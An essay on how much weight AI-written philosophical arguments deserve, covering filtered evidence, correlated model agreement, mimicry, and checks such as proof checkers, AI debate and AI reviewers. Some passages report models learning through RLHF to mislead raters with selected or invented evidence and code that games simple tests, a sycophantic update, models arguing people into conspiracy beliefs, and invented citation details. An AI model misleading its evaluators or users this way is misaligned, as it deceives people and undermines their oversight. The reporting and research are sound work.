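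Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, makes a related point in a blog post that Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes at length. He accepts that "a sound argument is a sound argument", but says readers have limited time and often limited expertise, so they need evidence about the quality of the evidence before they decide what to read and how closely to check it. He thinks the fact that an expert human wrote a text is evidence of this kind, and would be even if a model had produced the same words.

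One of the commenters, Dale Miller, replied that if a paper has appeared in *Ethics*, a leading journal, it hardly matters any more who wrote it. Another, writing as "Grumpy Logician", thought that published papers vary too much for that. A simple calculation supports the second view. Suppose a journal publishes whatever two referees both accept, and that each referee accepts 90% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones, erring independently of the other. If half of the human submissions are sound, then 84% of the published ones are. If a tenth of the AI submissions are sound, then 36% of the published ones are. Both figures are higher after review, but a large gap remains. Better referees would shrink the gap, and it wouldn't exist if AI submissions were sound as often as human ones.

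Eva and colleagues have a partial answer, though they propose it mainly to keep journals from being overwhelmed by submissions. They would require every AI paper to have a human sponsor who checks it and vouches for it, and they suggest limits such as one sponsored paper per philosopher per year. A sponsor with one chance a year has a reason to choose well, so the sponsored papers should be much better than a model's average output. Schwitzgebel would be less hopeful. He thinks that people who read a model's text to see whether they agree with it tend to accept it uncritically, including approximate words they would never have chosen themselves.

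Editors and referees give mixed reports about current submissions. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco wrote that he had never thought a suspected AI paper was good, because they went on for pages saying very little or had other serious problems. Easwaran, in the same discussion, said that such papers often contain an interesting idea that he would like to see someone write a good paper about. Both can describe only the papers they recognized as AI-written, and a good one might not have made them suspicious.

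### Arguments written to a fixed conclusion

When someone asks a model to defend a thesis, they have settled the conclusion before the model writes anything. In his 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs suggest which box it is in, but none is certain. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in box B and then fills the space above with reasons. How likely the bottom line is to be true depends on how the arguer chose it. He chose it because the owner of box B paid him, so the reasons he adds afterwards can't make it more likely to be true. If someone instead listed the signs first and then wrote down whichever conclusion the signs favoured, that conclusion would be evidence of where the diamond is.

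The arguer's reasons may all be true, though, and a listener who hears true facts about the boxes seems to have learned something. In a companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky argues that the listener should consider how the arguer selected the facts as well as the facts themselves.

The size of the correction can be surprising. Suppose there are ten independent signs, each of which points to the right box with probability 0.6. A listener who looks at three of them at random and finds that all three point to B should be 77% confident in B, starting from even odds. Now suppose the arguer examines all ten and presents three that point to B whenever he can find three. He can do so with probability 0.99 if the diamond is in B and 0.83 if it is in A. The listener should be only 54% confident. And if the arguer is the sort who mentions every sign in his favour, the listener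 can infer that the other seven point to A, and should be only about 16% confident. The same three true facts are good evidence, almost no evidence or strong contrary evidence, depending on the rule that chose them. (The primality test has the same feature, with its list of numbers that an author may or may not have picked to fit.)

Human authors also filter objections, since they tend to print the ones they can answer. A request to a model adds other filters. The user may have named the thesis or hinted at it, and may ask again if the first essay isn't convincing. A few retries can make the reader's own judgement almost useless as evidence that an argument is sound. Someone who accepts 40% of unsound arguments and asks for up to ten independent versions has a 0.99 probability of accepting one even if all ten are unsound.

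A user can easily test whether a convincing essay is evidence for its thesis by starting a fresh conversation and asking for the opposite thesis in otherwise the same words. The likelihood ratio compares how probable such an essay is if the thesis is true with how probable it is if the thesis is false. The user can't change whether, say, lying is always wrong, but can see what the model writes when told to argue that it isn't. If the second essay is just as good, with an equally neat reply to an equally serious objection, the user should conclude that the model could have defended either side and that the first essay's existence was no reason to believe its thesis.

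When one essay is clearly worse, the result is harder to interpret. A model will probably defend the view that the moon is hollow badly, partly because the view is false and partly because few capable people have ever defended it. For an unpopular philosophical view, the lack of good written defences may be the whole explanation. Two equally good essays don't show that their theses are equally likely, so the reader still has to rely on other evidence.

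A fixed conclusion also doesn't spoil an argument that the reader can check. Mathematicians usually decide which theorem they want to prove before they find the proof, and a defence lawyer who is paid to argue for a client may produce a genuine alibi. Filtering matters to the extent that the reader trusts the selection to be fair, for instance by assuming that the objections on the page are the main ones. A user with two opposed essays can at least see which objections each one left out.

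### Unseen arguments, and the same argument from five models

Even an unfiltered argument may be one of many, most of which the reader will never see. Nathan Ballantyne argues in *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014) that considering the people who might have been philosophers today, but aren't, can give us reason to abandon some of our views. Many able people died young or never had the chance to study philosophy. They would presumably have raised objections that nobody has thought of, and some of those might have been good objections to what we now believe.

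One could reply that the missing philosophers would mostly have agreed with us. The blog Rationally Speaking (2012) points out that this reply assumes philosophers have already explored the worthwhile positions on an issue quite thoroughly, much as a physicist might say that the evidence leaves no room for a good theory of matter without quarks. That could be true of some old questions, but it is harder to believe of a question that people took up ten years ago.

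An argument that a reader came across by chance carries as much weight as it would if no others existed. But the existence of unseen arguments should make the reader less sure that an argument is conclusive just because they can't think of an answer. If seven out of ten arguments that once looked unanswerable later received a good answer, the next one that looks unanswerable deserves something like 30% confidence, however convincing it feels.

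Asking a model for fifty objections to a view may not show whether philosophers have missed any. If all fifty are familiar, philosophers may have already found most of the good objections, or the model may mostly repeat what they have written. The second explanation is a serious possibility because different models converge on the same main arguments. A good new objection would be useful in either case, but the reader would still need to recognize it among the other forty-nine.

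In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes being unable to do this. He used to find unorthodox histories of the ancient world, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's, completely convincing, then find a rebuttal just as convincing, and then the answer to the rebuttal. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and that he should ignore the arguments and keep believing what most historians believe. He is the reader in the last row of the table, who accepts 90% of the sound arguments and 90% of the unsound ones, so his confidence after reading equals the base rate.

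A person who follows Alexander's policy everywhere can't learn anything surprising from an argument, and will go on believing a mistaken consensus. Alexander accepts this for subjects he is bad at, and thinks that experts should take arguments in their own field more seriously. Velikovsky needed years to write his books, but a model can now produce a competent case for nearly any view in a minute, and then the rebuttal and the answer to it. Many more people will therefore read arguments they can't judge, as Alexander did, and some won't realize that they can't judge them.

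When a reader can't judge an argument, asking several models and going with the majority looks like a sensible substitute. Goldman's paper has a calculation that shows when this helps. Let X and Y be two sources that both endorse a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint endorsement is

[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

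The left-hand factor is the weight of X's endorsement alone. Suppose it is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2, which takes even odds to 67%. If Y is just as good and makes its mistakes independently, the right-hand factor is also 2, and the reader should be 80% confident. If Y instead agrees with X whether or not H is true, as a guru's slavish follower would, the right-hand factor is 1 and the reader stays at 67%, even though Y is exactly as reliable as X. Y could also agree with X only 95% of the time, or 40%, and still add nothing, as long as the percentage is the same when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector.

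Two people in the same field may get their opinions from the same teachers even if they have never met, which Goldman thinks is extremely common. Models share even more of their sources, because they train on much of the same text and developers sometimes train one model on the output of another. If that text contains a popular but bad reply, five models will probably all give it. Suppose a reader is 67% confident in a reply after model X endorses it, and model Y agrees with X 95% of the time when X is right and 85% when X is wrong. Y's endorsement then raises the reader's confidence to 69%. Disagreement between the models is more informative under these assumptions, because it is rarer and happens three times as often when X is wrong as when X is right.

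Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence if the second has looked for flaws in the first one's reasons. Goldman gives this as one way an expert who has heard another's argument can still add support. A reader can do something similar by giving one model's argument to another and asking what is wrong with it. This helps only if the checking model is more likely to approve sound arguments than unsound ones. On the conceptual arguments that Cooper and colleagues collected, the best models rank objections considerably better than chance, so a check by one of them provides some evidence, though probably less than its confident tone suggests.

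### Mimicry

The problem discussed so far is that a model would have written a reply anyway. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain more generally why a signal loses its value in this way. Rattlesnakes are venomous, so a rattle is normally good evidence of venom. But nonvenomous gopher snakes have evolved to shake their tails in dry brush, which looks and sounds much the same.

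In their account, the model is the thing copied, here the rattlesnake. The mimic is the gopher snake, and the receiver is any animal that might attack. The rattlesnake's rattle is an observable feature, S1, that normally indicates a further feature, F, its venom. The gopher snake has a similar observable feature, S2. This is mimicry if the best explanation of S2 is how receivers react to its resemblance to S1, and not the presence of F in the gopher snake. A cloud shaped like a dog isn't a mimic, because nobody's reaction explains its shape.

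Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to a language model that answers "The capital of California is Sacramento". When a person writes that sentence, it indicates that the person knows the capital. The model writes it because people have written it, and because its developers wanted output that people could read as language. If people had written something else, the model would have too, even if Sacramento were still the capital. So without further argument, one can't infer from the sentence that the model knows the capital, as one could with a person.

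They are writing about consciousness, but the pattern also fits objections and replies well. S1 is a philosopher's reply, F is having weighed the objection, and S2 is the language model's reply. Preference training fits the definition especially closely, because readers' reactions directly determine which outputs become more common. Some human writing fits it too. A student who includes an objection and a rebuttal because the essay prompt demands them produces the signs of having thought about the other side, for a receiver who gives marks for those signs.

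Schwitzgebel and Pober claim only that S2 is no longer sufficient grounds for inferring F. A mimic can still have F. Some predators may find the viceroy butterfly toxic, although the usual explanation of its pattern is that it mimics the toxic monarch. In Pollock's terms, learning of the mimicry is an undercutting defeater, like learning that Herbert the ornithologist is incompetent. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that language models are not pure mimics after later training that rewards correct answers or success at a task. Imitation of human writing is therefore no longer the whole explanation of a model's mathematics, but it remains a much larger part of the explanation of its philosophy, where no program can check the answers.

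One objection is that a good enough mimic must actually have the feature it appears to have. If the easiest way to grow a monarch's colours were to make a toxic chemical, every convincing mimic would be toxic. Schwitzgebel and Pober grant the principle. They say that the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one, and that a mimic could fool a god-like receiver only by acquiring the feature. So how much a mimic needs depends on how hard its receivers are to fool. Most receivers are far from god-like, and language models have often fooled people quite easily.

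This makes the objection depend on how well readers detect unsound replies, which the earlier figures help to estimate. A receiver who accepts 90% of sound replies and 40% of unsound ones puts some pressure on a mimic to be sound, but still accepts many replies that only look sound. Experts who reject nearly all bad replies would accept far fewer of these. A few hundred expert ratings stopped Qwen from giving top marks to very bad objections, which suggests that models can meet a stricter standard when somebody applies one. The result is also some evidence that F was partly there already. The mimicry argument doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that the evidence has to come from experiments like that one, not from how thoughtful the model's essays sound.

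### A model's defence of its own consciousness

Suppose a model writes an essay claiming that it is conscious. It raises the objection that it only predicts text, and replies that human brains also work by prediction and nobody concludes from this that people feel nothing. The model seems to have special authority on the subject, like a person who reports being in pain. If it is conscious, ignoring the essay would be a terrible mistake.

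The essay is very weak evidence that the model is conscious. People have written a great deal about being conscious, including fiction in which machines plead for recognition, and philosophers have discussed both the objection and the reply. A model trained on all this could write the essay whether or not it was conscious, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The model can also write an essay arguing that it isn't conscious, and that isn't evidence either. Easwaran remarks in Daily Nous that about half of the AI-written papers he sees argue that AI can't be a testifier or a knower, but it would be odd to treat their conclusions as evidence about the models that wrote them.

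The essay's argument should be judged like any other, whoever wrote it. A reader can ask whether human brains work by prediction, and whether it would follow that prediction is enough for consciousness. (It wouldn't, since a thermostat and a person can both respond to heat, and that doesn't make the thermostat conscious.) But essays like this usually also include a premise such as "I notice something when I consider your question", which a reader can't check from the text. Like the list of numbers in the primality test, that premise supports the conclusion only for someone who trusts how it was produced, and that is what is in dispute.

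People routinely rely on each other's reports of this kind. Schwitzgebel and Pober would say this is justified because a child who cries or demands food is normally expressing real unhappiness or a real desire, not making sounds chosen to resemble someone else's. They conclude that a model's statements about its own consciousness leave open whether it is conscious, and they doubt that any other argument currently available would bring agreement.

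Such reports would be more informative if the model could not have copied them from human writing. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed testing machines without access to what people say about consciousness. If such a machine raised, unprompted, the possibility that its experience might survive without its body, copying would be a poor explanation. The test is hard to carry out with language models because they need an enormous amount of human writing for training. Removing the philosophy of mind would be feasible, but people mention pain, dreams and what things feel like throughout the rest.

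### What the text is good evidence of

A model's essay is often good evidence of what people have written about a topic. Suppose a model arguing that lying is wrong gives a particular reply 70% of the time if the reply is standard in the literature, and 5% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 14, so a reader who starts at even odds that the reply is standard should be 93% confident after seeing it. Training gives a reason to expect a large ratio, because predicting a familiar reply lowers the loss each time the reply appears in the training text, whether or not it is sound. For the same reason, the essay is weak evidence about whether lying is wrong.

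The absence of a reply is weaker evidence than its presence. On the same figures, if an essay doesn't mention the reply, the reader's confidence that the reply is standard should fall from 50% to 24%, and real essays leave out a lot. When Kim and colleagues asked models for as much variety as possible, each model still missed about half of the distinct arguments people had made. A reader who wants to know what objections exist should ask several times and in several ways, and shouldn't assume that the objections a model gives are the only ones.

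The details of a model's reply are less reliable than its general outline. A commenter at Daily Nous asked Claude for the source of a couplet from a famous epic poem. Claude named several wrong sources and, when told the right one, made up book and line numbers. OLMo reproduced a sentence about rents in Peterson but got the rent wrong. A model's essay may therefore be right that philosophers distinguish saying something false from presenting it as true, but wrong about which philosopher did so first.

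When little has been written about a subject, a model's objection and reply are evidence of how people argue about similar subjects. A model's reply about lending museum paintings to prisons, for example, probably doesn't come from an existing debate about such loans. If the reply suggests lending a copy, it shows that people who defend risky loans often suggest this. Readers have to work out mostly for themselves whether a copy would be good enough for the prisoners.

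On a well-covered subject, a model's essay can save a newcomer a good deal of searching, because it gives the usual objection and the usual answer in words the newcomer can look up. The most common omission is what critics wrote after that answer appeared, which a reader can ask for specifically.

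## How well readers and checks detect a bad argument in good form

The earlier calculation used an imaginary referee who accepted 40% of unsound arguments. To get a real figure, an experimenter would give readers sound and unsound arguments with the same form, like the two replies about novelists, and count how many of each they accept. Nobody seems to have done this with philosophers and arguments written by current models. Most studies address related questions, such as whether readers can tell who wrote a text or how highly they rate it.

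### Expert readers

An early test measured how well readers could tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from a language model's. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings and asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. For each question, readers had to pick out Dennett's answer from among four of the model's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected about 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did nearly as well as the experts, and people without that background were close to chance.

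GPT-3 is a very old model, but experts still find it hard to tell AI writing from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on this, includes one from 2025 in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones. These results give little evidence of how well readers detect bad arguments, because someone who can't tell Dennett's answers from a model's may still notice that one of them makes no sense.

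In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked for ratings of quality instead. Their three-year study appeared in a workshop volume in 2026. At the start, they recruited 16 philosophers and philosophy students, who each year proposed questions they thought would best distinguish people from machines. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a GPT model answered every question. The group then scored the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

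In 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.85 and the professors 3.45. GPT-4 nearly matched the professors in 2024 (3.75 to 3.82), and GPT-4.5 scored higher than them in 2025 (4.35 to 3.91). Its lead was largest in coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest in originality (3.8 to 3.6). It led by half a point in argumentative rigour, the closest of the six criteria to soundness.

It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-4.5 argued better than professors do in their papers.

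Nine of the original 16 raters were students and four were professors. The participants received 40 yuan a year (about six dollars), so the professors may not have spent long on their answers. Nobody planted mistakes, so the scores show which answers the raters liked, not which flaws they missed.

The same people were much less impressed in interviews. A master's student described attacking a model's argument about free will by deriving an absurd conclusion from it. The model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the published version of the study attributes the gap between the interviews and the ratings to people not updating their beliefs as models improve. Weinberg suspects that people were, to some extent, stubbornly raising their standards. Both reactions may also have been accurate. The raters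 scored finished answers that they couldn't question, and an argument that fails at the first unexpected objection can look fine until someone raises it.

Experts sometimes catch a bad inference. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed two papers by AI agents on subjects the researchers had published on. One agent had looked inside a model for useful signals, tried a few that didn't work, and concluded that no such signals existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the inference a "proof by example" fallacy and gave the paper the lowest possible score. The other paper got 2 out of 6. But both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow, so the form was bad too and gave them reason to be suspicious from the start.

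Referees evidently accept a good deal of AI-written text. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detector on a sample of nearly 12,000 philosophy papers published since 2021. About 12% of the text from 2026 scored above the detector's threshold. That doesn't show that the referees accepted bad arguments, since some of the papers may be good.

The AI Philosophy Competition should provide better examples. Its judges, who include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran, are assessing essays written mainly by AI, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. Entrants could submit up to three essays and had to explain how they produced them. The winning essays will show how good a selected AI essay can be, but not how often the judges overlook a flaw, unless other philosophers later find flaws in them.

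### General readers

Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring how often people accept bad arguments, because the experimenter knows which side is true. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Over three rounds, the model argued against the theory by responding to the reasons each person had given. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

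Participants in this experiment gave up false beliefs when they met good arguments, but all of them got arguments for the true side, so the experiment couldn't show whether truth made the difference. Costello and colleagues tested that in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) by instructing GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version had very similar effects.

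Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found much the same with quiz questions in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders, who earned a bonus for succeeding, moved accuracy by about 8 points in each direction. When people already get most answers right, their accuracy can fall further than it can rise, so the larger drop doesn't mean that falsehoods are more persuasive.

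When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A persuader limited to true statements has fewer arguments available for a false conclusion. Readers were much less protected when the model had no such limit and they had to spot the false statements themselves. The limit would also help less in philosophy, because an argument for a false view can consist of true statements and one doubtful premise that nobody can look up.

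### Training that exploits the rater

Readers' mistakes matter even more when developers train models on readers' judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training. People had a few minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story or written a working program. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the stories and 18% for the programs.

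The trained model had learned to select or invent evidence to support wrong answers about stories. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' simple tests. Nobody had told it to mislead anyone, but if only some wrong answers get past the raters, training makes those more common.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because tests with users had looked good.

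Preference training doesn't necessarily make models worse at judging arguments. Cooper and colleagues worried that it might, either because models learn to please users or because safety training discourages them from questioning accepted ideas. But in their tests of rating objections, generally stronger models still did better. A model could well become better both at judging arguments and at writing bad ones that people accept.

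Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a plan in which philosophers train AIs by evaluating their philosophical competence, and so create some that are better at philosophy than people are now. Training can average out many of the philosophers' mistakes if they are random, but if the philosophers regularly overlook the same kind of flaw in fluent prose, training will produce more of that flaw.

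### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Lean is probably the best known. Neither confident phrasing nor terrible writing affects the result, so a proof that passes is correct even if it is hard to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found them impossible to read without AI help. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

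OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. A sign error is a nearly ideal example of a bad argument in good form, because the proof has the same layout, the same confident tone and nearly the same symbols as a correct one. A tired reader can easily miss a minus that should be a plus, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

Even in mathematics, a checker leaves one job for people, which is to confirm that the formal statement means what the title of the paper says. A correct proof of the wrong theorem still passes. In philosophy much more is left over. Here is the bad reply about novelists, written for Lean:

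```
theorem reply {Statement : Type}
    (Lie Aloud InNovel : Statement → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ s, Lie s → Aloud s)
    (h2 : ∀ s, InNovel s → ¬ Aloud s) :
    ∀ s, InNovel s → ¬ Lie s :=
  fun s novel lie => h2 s novel (h1 s lie)
```

The line starting with h1 is the premise that every lie is spoken aloud, and h2 is the premise that nothing in a novel is. The last line is a valid proof that nothing in a novel is a lie, since a lie in a novel would have to be both spoken aloud and not spoken aloud. Replacing "Aloud" with "PresentedAsTrue" throughout gives the good reply, and the proof is otherwise identical. Lean can't distinguish the two replies because they differ in whether h1 is true, and h1 is an assumption.

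Writing the argument out like this is still useful. The essay made the claim that lying requires speech in half a sentence, on the way to a point about novelists. The formal version puts the claim on its own line, where a reader is more likely to think of the false label on the medicine bottle. But the translation can also hide an ambiguity. If an argument uses "free" to mean uncaused in one premise and unforced in another, and the translator gives both the same symbol, Lean will accept an inference that a careful reader of the English would reject.

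*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype of a system built around explicit premises, which Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It uses AI to investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections, and it keeps the results for later inquiries. Each argument lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own reasons and objections, so the system can record disputes about inferences as well as premises. Lean checks the arguments that have a formal version, and the system also has some tools for assessing probabilities.

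In Clay's example, a research system passes tests that it helped design, and the AI laboratory using it has to decide how much authority to give it. Someone could easily write a valid argument that the system deserves the authority, with the trustworthiness of the tests as one of its premises. Lean could quickly confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the laboratory would still have the difficult task of deciding whether the tests are trustworthy.

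Assigning probabilities to premises helps somewhat. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true together. For five independent premises at 90% each, that minimum is about 59% (0.9⁵), a useful warning when every step seems safe. But someone has to estimate each premise's probability. The developers know they have this problem, since Clay asks philosophers to help work out when a system like Pensatura would count as a success.

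Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, names decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics as fields that suit proof checkers better than other parts of philosophy do, because much of the work in these fields is finding out what follows from a set of principles. A proof that three attractive principles contradict each other is a discovery regardless of which of them is true. For the rest of philosophy, Strohmaier expects AI to map which combinations of views are consistent. That would narrow the choice, but several incompatible views could each be internally consistent.

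### Debate before a judge

Another kind of check gives the argument a real opponent, which a model's essay lacks. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than the systems do. They hoped that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models that had read a story argued over a question about it in front of a judge who hadn't read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some solid facts to rely on, which they wouldn't have in a debate about free will.

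In the more recent *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. People who read a debate between two models were about 10% more accurate than people who consulted a single model. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics. This test is probably closer to how debate would work in practice, and the gain is modest. The claims had accepted answers to score against, unlike most claims in philosophy.

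Long arguments cause a different problem, which is that an opponent can know that a step is false without knowing which one. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime and supports this by stating, for each of a thousand ranges, that the number has no factors in that range. The number isn't prime, so at least one of the statements is false. The opponent may know this from the Miller-Rabin test and still be unable to identify a false statement, because factoring a huge number is so hard. If the judge has time to examine only one range, the opponent will probably pick one where the statement is true, and will look wrong. In this case the opponent could explain the test instead, but an opponent who only has good reason to suspect an error somewhere in a long argument has nothing comparable to show the judge.

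Beth Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments in 2020. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability without having to find the flaw. If there are a thousand steps and the estimator gives each one 99.9%, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that a particular step should have a different probability, which requires knowing where the flaw is.

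They prove that an honest debater can win under this scheme without much more computing power than a dishonest one, given certain assumptions, mainly that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. That is a substantial assumption for a thousand-step argument, where raising the probability that each step is correct from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the probability that they all are from 37% to 90%. The theorem also concerns idealised debaters, so experiments are needed to show how well the scheme works with real models and human judges.

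### Models that supply the objections

A reader can also use a model only as a critic, by writing the argument, asking the model for objections, and deciding which ones are good. This doesn't require trusting the model, because the reader checks each objection.

Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025), in *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, recommend that students use language models to help them anticipate and answer objections, which is what proleptic reasoning means. They compare a model to a drunk tutor, who always sounds authoritative and is usually right, and they argue that even a wrong objection is useful because the student learns by working out why it is wrong. This is plausible for a student who can work it out, and Kudina and colleagues think models are most valuable to people who already know a lot about the subject. Their case rests on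 argument and classroom examples, and they didn't compare students who used models with students who didn't.

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers at American universities for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. Those with little experience of models tried GPT-4 during the interview. None of the philosophers thought that models could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They complained that the models avoided taking a position and could be talked into contradictions. When the philosophers pointed out a problem, a model would apologise and offer a correction that sounded convincing but didn't address the point. Several said they would prefer a more hostile critic.

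A user can fix part of this with a prompt, since asking for the harshest possible objections at least rules out bland neutrality. Models have also become much better at rating objections since 2024. The best evidence on the objections that models now write comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers could use the papers' code and look up other literature. They raised significant points more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their points were less often correct. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers.

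A model that often raises important but mistaken objections can be a tolerable assistant but is a bad judge, because an editor who counts its objections will reject good papers. An author can take the time to read them and discard the mistaken ones. In Drucker and Mahowald's game, human raters accepted about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples. At that rate, a philosopher who needs ten minutes to assess each one would get two good ones an hour, which seems a reasonable use of the time.

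Other comparisons of AI and human reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better on every measure they tried, even though the human reviews came from well-paid experts. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the judges were another AI and former journal editors. Since judges can overrate fluent writing, their preference for the AI reviews is weaker evidence than a count of correct points would be. King and Worthington also cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

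*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares review scores with acceptance decisions rather than asking people which reviews they prefer. It covers about 8,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, that each had at least one human and one AI review. When an accepted and a rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures are 80% and 75%. Human and AI reviews together did better than human reviews alone, so the AI reviews were of some use. However, an accepted paper isn't necessarily right, and the people who made the decisions had seen the scores.

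A critic who sees only the text will also miss some problems. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, points out that current automated reviewers aren't designed to detect invented citations, results that nobody can verify, or methods that differ from what the code does. The system's developers had human experts review its papers and also audited each paper against the underlying files. For a philosophical argument, the equivalent is to check whether the critics said what the text attributes to them.

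### Cost and coverage

The checks differ in what they cost and in what a reader learns when an argument passes.

| Check | Main cost | What a pass shows | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general reader | A few minutes | The argument is persuasive | False claims that sound plausible |
| An expert reader | Hours of a specialist's time | A competent person found no serious flaw | Flaws that fluent prose hides, or that appear only under questioning |
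| A proof checker | Translation into formal language | The conclusion follows from the stated premises | False premises and inaccurate translations |
| A debate | Computing and the judge's time | The opponent couldn't convince the judge of a flaw | Flaws nobody can locate, and judges who are easily swayed |
| Objections from a model, weighed by a person | Computing, plus a few minutes per objection | The argument survived those objections | Objections the model didn't think of, and mistakes in weighing them |

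Computing is getting cheaper relative to specialists' time. OpenAI said that its average mathematical result took about three hours of computing, while a good referee may need days for a difficult paper. It therefore makes sense to run the automatic checks first, so that the expert doesn't spend an afternoon on an argument with an invalid step. Computing can still become a serious expense, though. Pensatura already uses around two billion tokens a day, and Clay expects that to rise at least fiftyfold by the end of March 2027.
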